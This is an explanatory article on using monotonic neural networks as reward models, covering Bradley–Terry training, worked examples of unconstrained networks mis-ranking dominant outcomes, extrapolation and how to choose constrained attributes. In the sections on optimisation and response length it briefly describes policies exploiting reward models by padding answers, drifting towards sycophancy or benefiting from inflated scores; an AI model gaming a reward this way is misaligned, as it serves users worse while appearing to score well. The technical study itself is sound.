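# Monotonic neural networks as reward models

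## Reward models, human comparisons and monotone relationships

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives higher scores to outcomes people prefer. An outcome can be a chatbot's answer, a car design or a plan for running a reservoir. The structure of a monotonic neural network guarantees that its output never falls when certain inputs rise. If accuracy is one of those inputs, a monotonic reward model cannot give an answer a lower score merely because the answer became more accurate. The guarantee matters most when there are few human judgements, because they leave most of an ordinary network's scores undetermined.

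### What the scores are for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model does the scoring because a training run produces more answers than people could rate.

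The same scores can also rank finished outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for reward models and tested how well it predicted results in both best-of-N sampling and training. Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results well but training results less well. Training results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes another use, selecting training data, in which developers score a pool of examples and fine-tune on the best.

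Outside language models, a reward model can help choose the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) considers an engineer whose expensive test, such as a vehicle-safety simulation, returns several measurements. A decision maker picks the better of two sets of measurements. The reward model learns from these choices, and a second model predicts the measurements for untried designs. Together, the models indicate which design is most worth testing next, and the cycle repeats.

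The inputs differ a good deal between these settings. Wang and colleagues feed their network a handful of named measurements, each with an obvious good direction. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a typical language-model reward model as a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The new layer takes learned features as input, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, and nobody can say in advance whether increasing a particular feature should raise the score. Monotonicity therefore applies most naturally to reward models that take attributes, meaning numerical inputs with a known meaning, such as accuracy, cost or a judge's score. Text can have attributes too, but someone has to measure them before the model can use them.

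### Why human labels are scarce

Human feedback usually takes the form of comparisons, in which a person judges which of two outcomes is better. Liu and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate that each comparison costs about $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a large effort to train open reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months.

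Individual labels are also not very reliable. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its authors independently judged the same 50 pairs of helpfulness answers and agreed on 80% of them. On 50 pairs of summaries they agreed on only 60%, when chance alone would give 50%. The samples are small, but Banerjee and colleagues cite an older agreement rate of only 63% for helpfulness data.

Language models can provide a cheap substitute for human comparisons by writing both answers and picking the winner, for one to two cents a pair. Banerjee and colleagues found that at equal cost such synthetic data matched or beat every human source they tried. However, they trained language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and a language model judged the results, which may favour data labelled by a language model. Still, a developer who wants a generally helpful chatbot may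 have enough usable comparisons. Comparisons are harder to obtain when they must reflect one particular person's preferences, because there is no obvious substitute for that person. Wang and colleagues, for example, start their optimisation with 10 or 20 comparisons from a single decision maker, depending on the problem, and add one per round.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records a winner, while a reward model outputs a number, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B depend on the gap between their scores:

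P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training looks for the r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

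Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A roughly four times in five. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.70, and the next training step will push the two scores towards each other. Other losses can be used instead. Wang and colleagues use a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the preferred outcome's score is higher by a set margin.

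These formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability and the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a reward model from one that adds 100 to every score. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own. Liu and colleagues describe this in terms of identifiability, since pairwise data determine only differences in reward. In language-model work, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt.

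Rescaling the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted probabilities. If every score is multiplied by ten, the ranking does not change, but the gap of 1.5 becomes 15 and the predicted probability rises from 0.82 to almost exactly 1. Wang and colleagues consider this sensitivity a weakness of the plain Bradley–Terry model and describe the usual fix, which is to multiply the gap by a factor β. Some variants that Liu and colleagues survey give each annotator a separate β, larger for people whose choices follow the underlying reward more closely. Once β is free, the scale of r is arbitrary as well. Only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same under every shift and positive rescaling. A requirement such as "the score never falls when accuracy rises" concerns only order, so it is the kind of requirement a model can learn from comparisons.

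### The network that computes the score

The Bradley–Terry model does not specify the form of the function r. A common choice for numerical inputs is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation. *MonoNet* (2019) writes a layer's output as σ(Wh + b), where h is the layer's input, W holds the weights, b holds the biases and σ is the activation. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer of a reward model has a single unit, whose output is the score. Without activations, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, unable to represent curves or interactions. Most common activations never decrease as their input rises, so the sign of a weight determines whether a unit's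 output rises or falls with the corresponding input. The output of a unit with weights 0.8 for accuracy and −0.3 for clarity rises with accuracy and falls with clarity, and a negative weight in the next layer reverses both effects. In an unconstrained network, training may give any weight either sign. A network of the size Wang and colleagues use, with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units, has 1,321 weights and biases when it takes two attributes.

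### Monotone inputs and dominance

A reward model is monotone in an input if the score never falls when that input rises and the other inputs stay fixed. In symbols, r is monotone in input i if r(x) ≥ r(x′) for any two outcomes x and x′ that agree everywhere else and have xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ. The condition must hold at every setting of the other inputs, so a model whose score rises with accuracy in clear answers but falls with it in unclear ones is not monotone in accuracy.

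The builder of a model often knows the direction of effect for only some inputs. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) defines monotonicity for this case by requiring that the output not fall when one or more inputs in a chosen subset rise and all inputs outside it stay fixed. A model that meets this condition is partially monotone. It can use the remaining inputs in any way that fits the data.

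Take three answers to the same question, each with marks out of ten for accuracy and clarity:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

A is more accurate and clearer than B, so A dominates B. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every constrained attribute and better on at least one, with the unconstrained inputs equal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same relation, called Pareto dominance, to discard options that no sensible user would pick. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A is more accurate and C is clearer.

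If r is monotone in both attributes, it must score A at least as high as B. Raising B's accuracy from 7 to 8 cannot lower the score, and then raising its clarity from 5 to 6 cannot lower it either, so r(8, 6) ≥ r(8, 5) ≥ r(7, 5). This holds even if no one ever wrote an answer with marks (8, 5). The gap r(A) − r(B) is therefore zero or more, so under Bradley–Terry the predicted probability that people prefer A is at least one half.

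Unconstrained inputs weaken the conclusion. If the model also takes length in words as an unconstrained input, and A has 400 words while B has 150, then A no longer dominates B and the model may rank either one higher.

Knowledge of this kind also reduces the number of labels needed. Liu and colleagues show that comparing two responses adds little information about the reward model when the result is nearly certain beforehand. A builder who is already sure that people will prefer A to B therefore gains little by paying for that comparison, but an unconstrained network has no access to that certainty unless its training data includes such pairs.

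For some attributes, less is better. Hayes and colleagues' guide gives the example of a traveller who wants high comfort and reliability but low journey time and cost. If the score should fall as cost rises, the network can be given minus the cost. A price of 3 cents then enters as −3 and a price of 5 cents as −5. The cheaper answer has the larger input, so a network that is monotone in this input cannot score the more expensive answer higher if the other inputs are equal. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) similarly multiplies a decreasing network output by −1 to make it increasing. Some architectures let the user set the direction for each input. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) models a physical energy that increases with entropy and decreases with volume, and specifies these directions by passing the network the list [1, −1].

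### The assumption from economics

The usual reason to expect monotone preferences comes from economics, where utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. A reward model is in effect a learned estimate of utility. Wang and colleagues, citing the microeconomics textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, call monotonicity a fundamental property of utility functions in conventional theory. It means that a person's utility does not fall when the amount of a desired good increases and everything else stays the same. This depends on the good being desired. The people who live around a reservoir, for example, want its level to stay within a range, so neither more water nor less is always better, and reversing the sign of the water level would not make the relationship monotone.

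The monotonicity assumption applies only to the attributes that people care about, not to how those attributes come about. Wang and colleagues note that a customer can sensibly compare two cars on speed, power and fuel consumption, but not on the abstract design variables behind them. A thicker panel may make a car safer up to a point, but beyond that it only adds weight. The reward model can still be monotone in safety, because a separate model maps panel thickness to safety.

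Where the assumption does hold, it restricts the shape of r very little. It allows diminishing returns, as in one of the test problems of Wang and colleagues, where the decision maker's utility from each attribute y is (1 − e^(−0.35y)) / 0.35. The first unit of y adds 0.84 to utility and the sixth adds only 0.15, but utility never decreases. The assumption also allows increasing returns, and it allows a product of attributes, in which a gain in one is worth more when the others are already high.

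Monotonicity also allows any trade-off between attributes. A rule that adds twice the accuracy to the clarity gives A 22, B 19 and C 19. A rule that adds the accuracy to twice the clarity gives A 20, B 17 and C 23. Both rules are monotone and put A above B, but the first puts A above C and the second puts C above A. A third monotone rule takes the lower of the two marks, as someone might who cares only about an answer's weakest side. It gives A 6, B 5 and C 5.

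Under that third rule, a higher mark doesn't always raise the score. If A's accuracy rises from 8 to 10, its score stays at 6 because clarity is still the lower mark. The definition used here allows this, since it only requires that the score not fall. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version, in which a dominating outcome must have strictly higher utility. Under the weaker definition, a network that gives every outcome the same score counts as monotone, so the constraint cannot by itself make a reward model useful.

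A positively weighted sum is the simplest monotone utility, and many systems use nothing more complex. In both papers, Hayes and colleagues argue that some preferences do not fit a weighted sum, for instance when every objective has to reach a minimum level. Monotonicity is a much weaker assumption than linearity. It determines the order of two outcomes whenever one dominates the other, even if the shape of the utility function is unknown. Human comparisons are needed to order other pairs, such as A and C.

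## Why an unconstrained network gives unreasonable scores when data are few

A reward model can agree with every comparison in its training data and still score a dominant outcome below one that it dominates. An example with two attributes and two comparisons is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two comparisons and a missing sign

Take three outcomes, A = (0.2, 0.8), B = (0.5, 0.5) and C = (0.8, 0.2), where more of either attribute is better. A person prefers C to B and B to A. The simplest reward model is a linear score, r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is a network with one unit and no activation. A fourth outcome, D = (0.8, 0.8), appears in neither comparison. Two possible sets of weights give these scores:

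| Outcome | Attributes | Weights (1, −1) | Weights (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| D | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 1.20 |

Both sets of weights rank C above B and B above A, so both fit the person's choices. They differ on D, which matches C on the first attribute and has four times as much of the second. D dominates C, yet weights (1, −1) give D a score of 0 and C 0.6. Under those weights, D only ties with B, which is worse on both attributes.

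The Bradley–Terry loss cannot resolve the disagreement. Multiplying the weights (1, 0.5) by four gives (4, 2) and leaves the ranking unchanged. The score gap between C and B is then 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as under (1, −1), and the gap between B and A is also 0.6 under both sets of weights. Both sets therefore give a loss of 0.44 per comparison. For these comparisons, the loss depends only on w₁ − w₂, so they contain no information about the sign of w₂.

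### Why training reaches the bad answer

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the loss. For a comparison with difference vector d, meaning the attributes of the chosen outcome minus those of the rejected one, the step is

w ← w + η (1 − sigmoid(w·d)) d,

where η is the step size. The factor in brackets is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is always positive, so every step adds a positive multiple of d to the weights.

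In the example, C − B and B − A both equal (0.3, −0.3), so weights that start at zero remain a multiple of (1, −1) throughout training. With η = 1 and averaging over the two comparisons, the first step gives (0.15, −0.15). The second weight is negative only because the winner happened to have less of the second attribute in both comparisons.

Throughout training, the weights have the form (c, −c), so D's score is 0.8c − 0.8c = 0 and C's is 0.6c. A larger c always lowers the loss, so c keeps growing. The predicted probability that the person prefers C to D is 0.65 when c = 1 and 0.95 when c = 5, so longer training raises the probability of a wrong prediction. The model always gives the same probability to the person preferring C to B, which is a choice the person actually made.

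Starting from better weights only delays this. From (1, 0.5), each step raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. The second weight turns negative once it has fallen by more than 0.5, and the loss keeps falling after that.

The example is a special case of a known result. Fitting a linear score to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the difference vectors. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if some linear score classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible for weights of a given length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the length of the weight vector as growing without limit while its direction settles. Both differences in the example point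 along (1, −1), so that is the maximum-margin direction.

The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses large margins to explain why training can find a solution that works on new data when many other solutions fit the training data equally well. But standard margin guarantees apply only to new examples from the same source as the training examples. The difference D − C is (0, 0.6), and the person never saw a pair that differed in that way.

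### Why extra parameters and regularisation do not help

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that linear networks, which have layers but no activations, converge to the same maximum-margin direction whatever their depth, for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss.

Activations make a network more flexible, which enlarges the set of scores that fit the two comparisons. The result for linear scores doesn't carry over exactly, and an MLP might happen to rank D first, but nothing in the data trains it to do so. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a roughly similar result for nonlinear networks. Training changes a prediction only through directions in the network's gradients that the training examples occupy, so inputs that depend on other directions receive weak or ambiguous corrections.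 In one test, a network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed in its gradient features.

The usual form of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favours the wrong answer in this example. Weights (1, −1) and (4, 2) produce the same training gaps, but their squared lengths are 2 and 20. Any component along (1, 1) increases the penalty without changing a training gap, so the best penalised weights are a multiple of (1, −1), however strong the penalty. A stronger penalty lowers the predicted probability that C beats D but never reverses the order.

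One more well-chosen comparison would fix the problem. If the person also compares D with C and picks D, the data gain the difference vector (0, 0.6), and the maximum-margin direction becomes (3, 1). The scores become 1.4 for A, 2.0 for B, 2.6 for C and 3.2 for D. A builder who already knows that the second attribute is desirable can get the right sign without that comparison by requiring positive weights. A later section refits the example this way.

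### Why comparison data contain so many trade-offs

Real data often have the same gap as these two comparisons on a single line. People mostly judge trade-offs, because comparisons with an obvious winner add little information. Wang and colleagues show the decision maker only outcomes they have already measured, because a person who picks an unattainable option would be disappointed later. When the objectives conflict, those outcomes may never include one that dominates the others, as D does.

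The method for choosing questions can make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues build on a rule that values a pair of outcomes by the expected utility of the better one. Under a monotone reward model, if one outcome dominates the other, the better one is already known, and the dominated outcome adds nothing to the pair's value. Pairing the dominant outcome with any outcome that might be better than it gives a higher value. The rule therefore tends to avoid the comparisons from which an unconstrained network could learn the sign of each effect.

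Dominated pairs are also rare because one outcome must be better on every attribute to dominate another. If k attributes vary independently, the chance that one of two random outcomes is better on all of them is 2^(1−k), which is one in two for two attributes, one in 16 for five and one in 512 for ten. The chance is even lower when attributes trade off against each other.

Some data collection has the opposite effect. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, consider people who cannot choose between, say, a faster drive and a safer one. In their theoretical model, people clearly prefer one option when it dominates the other, and cannot compare the two when objectives conflict. Drago, Mussi and colleagues note that developers commonly discard pairs that people decline to rank. The remaining pairs should include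 a larger share of dominated ones, which helps a network learn the signs but loses information about trade-offs.

Trade-offs can also determine the sign of an attribute's effect, if the comparisons differ in enough directions. Suppose the person prefers (0.7, 0.9) to C, giving up a little of the first attribute for a lot of the second. For a linear score this requires 0.7w₂ > 0.1w₁, and the earlier choices require w₁ > w₂. Together they force w₂ to be positive, even though neither outcome dominates the other. For a nonlinear network, differing in enough directions is not sufficient, because an attribute's effect may have one sign near those outcomes and another elsewhere.

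### What happens outside the range of the data

The most common activation is ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The final piece continues forever beyond the last crease.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's predictions become linear along directions from the origin almost as soon as the data end. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99. Their proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained on numerical targets with squared loss, but the same pattern appeared in experiments with other depths and widths.

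The resulting errors can be large even for a simple curve. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on x² between −3 and 3 and tested them out to ±6. If a ReLU network keeps its slope of about 6 from the edge of the data, it predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. With sigmoid activations, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Adding layers to a ReLU network creates more linear pieces inside the data range, but the outermost pieces still extend indefinitely.

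Rocha and colleagues limit this claim to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. They cite other work in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs drift towards a constant far from the data. The claim covers a small MLP that takes a few named attributes, but the scores of a reward model built on a language model may level off instead.

A wrong slope at the edge of the data matters most for a reward model when its sign is wrong. Suppose buyers have compared electric cars with ranges of up to 500 km, and extra range is worth little to them near that limit. The true score is almost flat there, so a few careless choices can make the last piece of the fitted score slope slightly downwards. The score then keeps falling with every kilometre beyond 500, even though no buyer objected to a longer range.

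A ReLU network may fail to recover even a linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that it will succeed with enough data if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs took only negative values. They connect this to spurious correlation, as when every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert. A, B and C have a similar defect. Their two attributes always add up to 1, so the data include no example with a higher total.

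*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, since the training data do not determine how a function continues beyond them. In its example, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data. If the builder knows that the curve repeats, giving the network sin x and cos x as inputs makes distant points look like ones it was trained on. Knowing that a score should never fall as an attribute rises is weaker knowledge, but it also limits how the function can continue.

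### Why an optimiser finds the errors

Reward models are used to guide a search, so their errors matter when the search can reach the outcomes they misjudge. Suppose an optimiser may choose any outcome with both attributes between 0 and 1. With weights (1, −1), it chooses (1, 0), which has none of the second attribute. The ideal outcome, (1, 1), scores 0. An accuracy test on A, B and C would not reveal this error, because the model ranks all three correctly.

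Searching for high scores also favours overestimates when the errors are random. If a reward model scores 100 equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Best-of-N sampling selects candidates this way, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the same overestimates.

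In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the decision maker judges the measured result of each chosen design, which provides a partial check, but only after an expensive test. When a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, there may be no new human comparisons to expose the error. A monotone reward model rules out mistakes like the one about C and D, but it cannot detect whether someone has inflated the attribute scores it receives, which a later section discusses.

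### Evidence from language-model reward models

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two quantities that govern how well a reward model can learn from comparisons. The first is the margin, which here means the gap between the true scores of two answers. A small estimation error is less likely to reverse a large gap. The second is connectivity:

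connectivity = smallest value of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

Here f and g are any two scores the model could represent, and Δf and Δg are the gaps they give to a pair of answers. The numerator averages their disagreement over the training comparisons, and the denominator measures their disagreement about test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is low when two scores nearly agree on the training pairs but differ on the test set. In the A, B, C, D example, weights (1, −1) and (4, 2) give identical training gaps but disagree about D, so connectivity is zero. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the error in score gaps is proportional to 1 / connectivity, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

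The first test of the theory used synthetic data with 16 items. Connectivity fell when rejected answers were either extremely easy or extremely hard to tell from good ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They then took 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and trained a linear score on the frozen internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four reward models on the same test set from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

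| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins but beat the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by about four points, and its connectivity was much higher. UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy, the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. The pattern fits the theory, but a comparison of four datasets that differ in many other ways cannot establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with only a quarter of its connectivity. Another reward model also supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model. And because the inputs were learned features with no known good direction, the experiment cannot show how many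 errors contradicted dominance.

Reward models that are about equally accurate on data like their training set can differ widely on data from other sources. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with the scores implied by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on data like the training set and in 95% on data from other sources, where both kinds lost accuracy. The networks had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

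When human comparisons are scarce, developers can also generate more training pairs from the ones they have. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 pairs and made artificial ones by adding small random changes to a compressed version of the language model's features. They used the resulting reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, and a stronger reward model graded the chosen answer. On HH-RLHF, the average grade rose from 1.43 to 2.20 when the artificial pairs expanded the data eightfold. With only 100 original pairs, a fourfold expansion raised it from 0.68 to 0.93.

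These gains suggest that a small dataset contains more usable information than ordinary training extracts. But each artificial answer stays close to a real one and keeps its label as preferred or rejected, so the method can't determine whether a feature should raise or lower the score if the original pairs leave that open. Suppose we add many copies of A, B and C with small random changes, equally likely in every direction. The average difference between winner and loser still points along (1, −1), and the best linear score for the enlarged dataset still puts C above D.

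## Choosing which inputs to constrain

When the comparisons don't determine the sign of an effect, as with D's second attribute, the builder has to choose it. A wrong sign builds a mistake into every score the model gives, so the builder needs to decide on each attribute separately before training starts.

### A procedure for each attribute

Banks face a similar choice when they predict which borrowers will default. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, sets out a protocol for them. It combines economic reasoning, earlier research and evidence from the training data alone, and it includes a check that each variable's numerical order matches its meaning. Variables with mixed evidence stay unconstrained. A reward model has an additional source of evidence, because the builder can ask people directly. The procedure then has five steps:

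1. List the attributes that people care about and that someone can measure.
2. State the good direction of each, and check that the numbers run that way.
3. Look for a realistic situation in which people would want less of the attribute, with everything else on the list equal.
4. Ask a few people to choose between outcomes where one dominates the other.
5. Constrain the attribute, transform it, or leave it free.

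The check in step 2 catches simple mistakes. If 1 is the top mark on a satisfaction survey, the network's input should be the negative of the mark. Step 3 depends on the whole list of inputs, because monotonicity concerns the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. For example, some buyers prefer a more expensive wine because they take the price as a sign of quality. But if the list already includes measured quality, hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same wine.

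The dominance questions in step 4 add little to the training data if the builder is right, so only a few are worth asking. They work best when the two outcomes differ a lot on the attribute. Wang and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two options have nearly the same utility, so a surprising choice between very different options is less likely to be a mistake. A few questions can miss rare exceptions. If people want less of an attribute in 10% of situations, 20 questions about randomly chosen situations have a 12% chance of including none of them. Questions about extreme values and the exceptions that came up in step 3 are better than questions about random situations.

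For some of the attributes in this section, the procedure might give these results:

| Attribute | Better direction | Realistic exception | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a factual answer | More | None found | Constrain |
| Cost | Less | None, if quality is also listed | Constrain minus the cost |
| Length in words | Unclear | Padding, or a request for a long essay | Leave free or transform |
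| Reservoir level | Middle | Drought and flood | Use distance from the ideal |
| Helpfulness | More | A dangerous request | Constrain by safety |

### Why the inputs need names

The last layer of a language-model reward model takes an embedding, which is the list of learned features for an answer. If we multiply both feature 17 and its weight by −1, every answer keeps the same score, but a score that used to rise with feature 17 now falls with it. A rule that the score must rise with feature 17 is therefore unrelated to what people prefer. If training also adjusts the layers below, they can learn each feature with whichever sign the rule requires, so the rule restricts almost nothing. If those layers are frozen, the rule restricts the model arbitrarily. Images have the same problem, since nobody prefers a photograph because one particular pixel is brighter.

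One solution is to add named attributes to the embedding. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave a reward model four: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF. With text alone, none of the models reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 (chance gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). With the four attributes, the best model reached 0.84.

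Oprea and Bâra left all the signs free, and the procedure suggests constraining only one. Lower toxicity is usually better. Refusing is good or bad depending on the request, the right length varies, and an answer that merely repeats the question would be extremely similar to it. Even for toxicity, a negative weight would not be enough. Their score is

r = w·h + φ·f + (interactions between h and f),

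where h is the embedding and f holds the four attributes. The effect of toxicity is its weight in φ plus an interaction term that changes with the text, and that term can outweigh a negative weight. A builder would have to constrain the sum of the two.

An unconstrained embedding also weakens the guarantee. Dominance requires the unconstrained inputs to be equal, and two different answers almost never have the same embedding. A model that is monotone in toxicity but unconstrained in hundreds of text features may still give the more toxic of two real answers the higher score. The constraint orders real outcomes only when there are few enough unconstrained inputs that two outcomes can have the same values for all of them.

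### Teaching an attribute by demonstration

Some qualities are easy to recognise but have no ready measurement. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup and should keep it away from a laptop. The robot's raw input includes 27 position coordinates for its joints and the objects around it, but no coordinate is consistently better when higher or lower. The relevant quantity is the horizontal distance between the cup and the laptop.

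Bobu and colleagues let a person teach such an attribute through feature traces. The person places the robot arm where the attribute is strongest, here directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the attribute is absent. Each state on the path should have a higher attribute value than every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in their reward experiments, provides 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. A small network learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the attribute instead of the reward.

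The order of states within each trace does not show how states in different traces compare, so a second loss pushes the network to give all starting states the same high value and all final states the same low value. If a trace begins or ends partway, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

An expert taught the real arm six attributes, including height above the table, keeping the cup upright and keeping a distance from a person. Bobu and colleagues measured the error on 10,000 positions from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for table height and laptop distance. An attribute that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. Training on positions and orientations together was difficult because the two were spuriously correlated, so each network received only one or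 the other.

Twelve volunteers, all with a technical background, then taught three attributes in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their errors were far below those of an untrained network and not significantly different from the expert's (p = 0.096), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

Bobu and colleagues also compared rewards built on these attributes with a network that learned its reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task. When the robot lacked only one attribute, teaching that attribute separately gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, even when volunteers taught it. When the robot started with no attributes, expert teaching still did better on rewards that combined two or three of them, but the volunteers' attributes gave no reliable advantage. The direct method had better training data in that last comparison, because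 it used expert demonstrations from the real arm while the volunteers dragged a simulated one with a cursor.

A learned attribute of this kind has a known direction, so a reward model can be monotone in it. The monotonicity guarantee then applies to the network's estimate of the quality, and errors in that estimate carry over to the reward. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to struggle with abstract qualities such as comfort, because it is unclear which movement would demonstrate them.

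### Response length

Length looks like a natural attribute to constrain because it is easy to measure and longer answers often win comparisons, but people's preferences explain only part of why they win. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers and that some users explicitly ask for long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which reward-model scores rose with length when the extra words carried information, and others in which the relationship flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens. Another part comes from spurious correlations in the training set, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines length bias as the resulting preference for longer answers.

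If the score may never fall with length, a policy can pad its answers without penalty. The opposite constraint, that the score may never rise with length, would penalize useful detail. Even milder corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. Undoing the overcorrection changed the rewards of short answers by less than 10% but those of some long answers by up to 20%.

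The other attributes on the list can determine in which direction to constrain length. Suppose one of them counts how many of the user's questions an answer resolves. If two answers resolve the same number, the longer one's extra words are more likely to be padding, so a preference for brevity is easier to defend. Without that attribute, length is partly a proxy for coverage, and the builder should leave it unconstrained.

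Fixing length alone may also leave related problems in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues on two weaknesses in reward models, length bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When they optimised a policy to exploit only one of these, it also showed more of the other.

### A best value in the middle

People often want more of something only up to a point. If they are indifferent beyond it, the score is flat there and still monotone. For example, the laptop attribute reaches zero at 30 cm, and moving the cup further away makes no difference. A transformation is necessary only when more becomes worse, as with the reservoir.

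Suppose residents want the water at 50 metres. The simplest solution is to replace the level x with minus its distance from the ideal, −|x − 50|, and make the score monotone in this new value. Levels of 48 and 53 metres become −2 and −3, so the model must score 48 at least as high as 53, even if the residents fear drought more than flooding.

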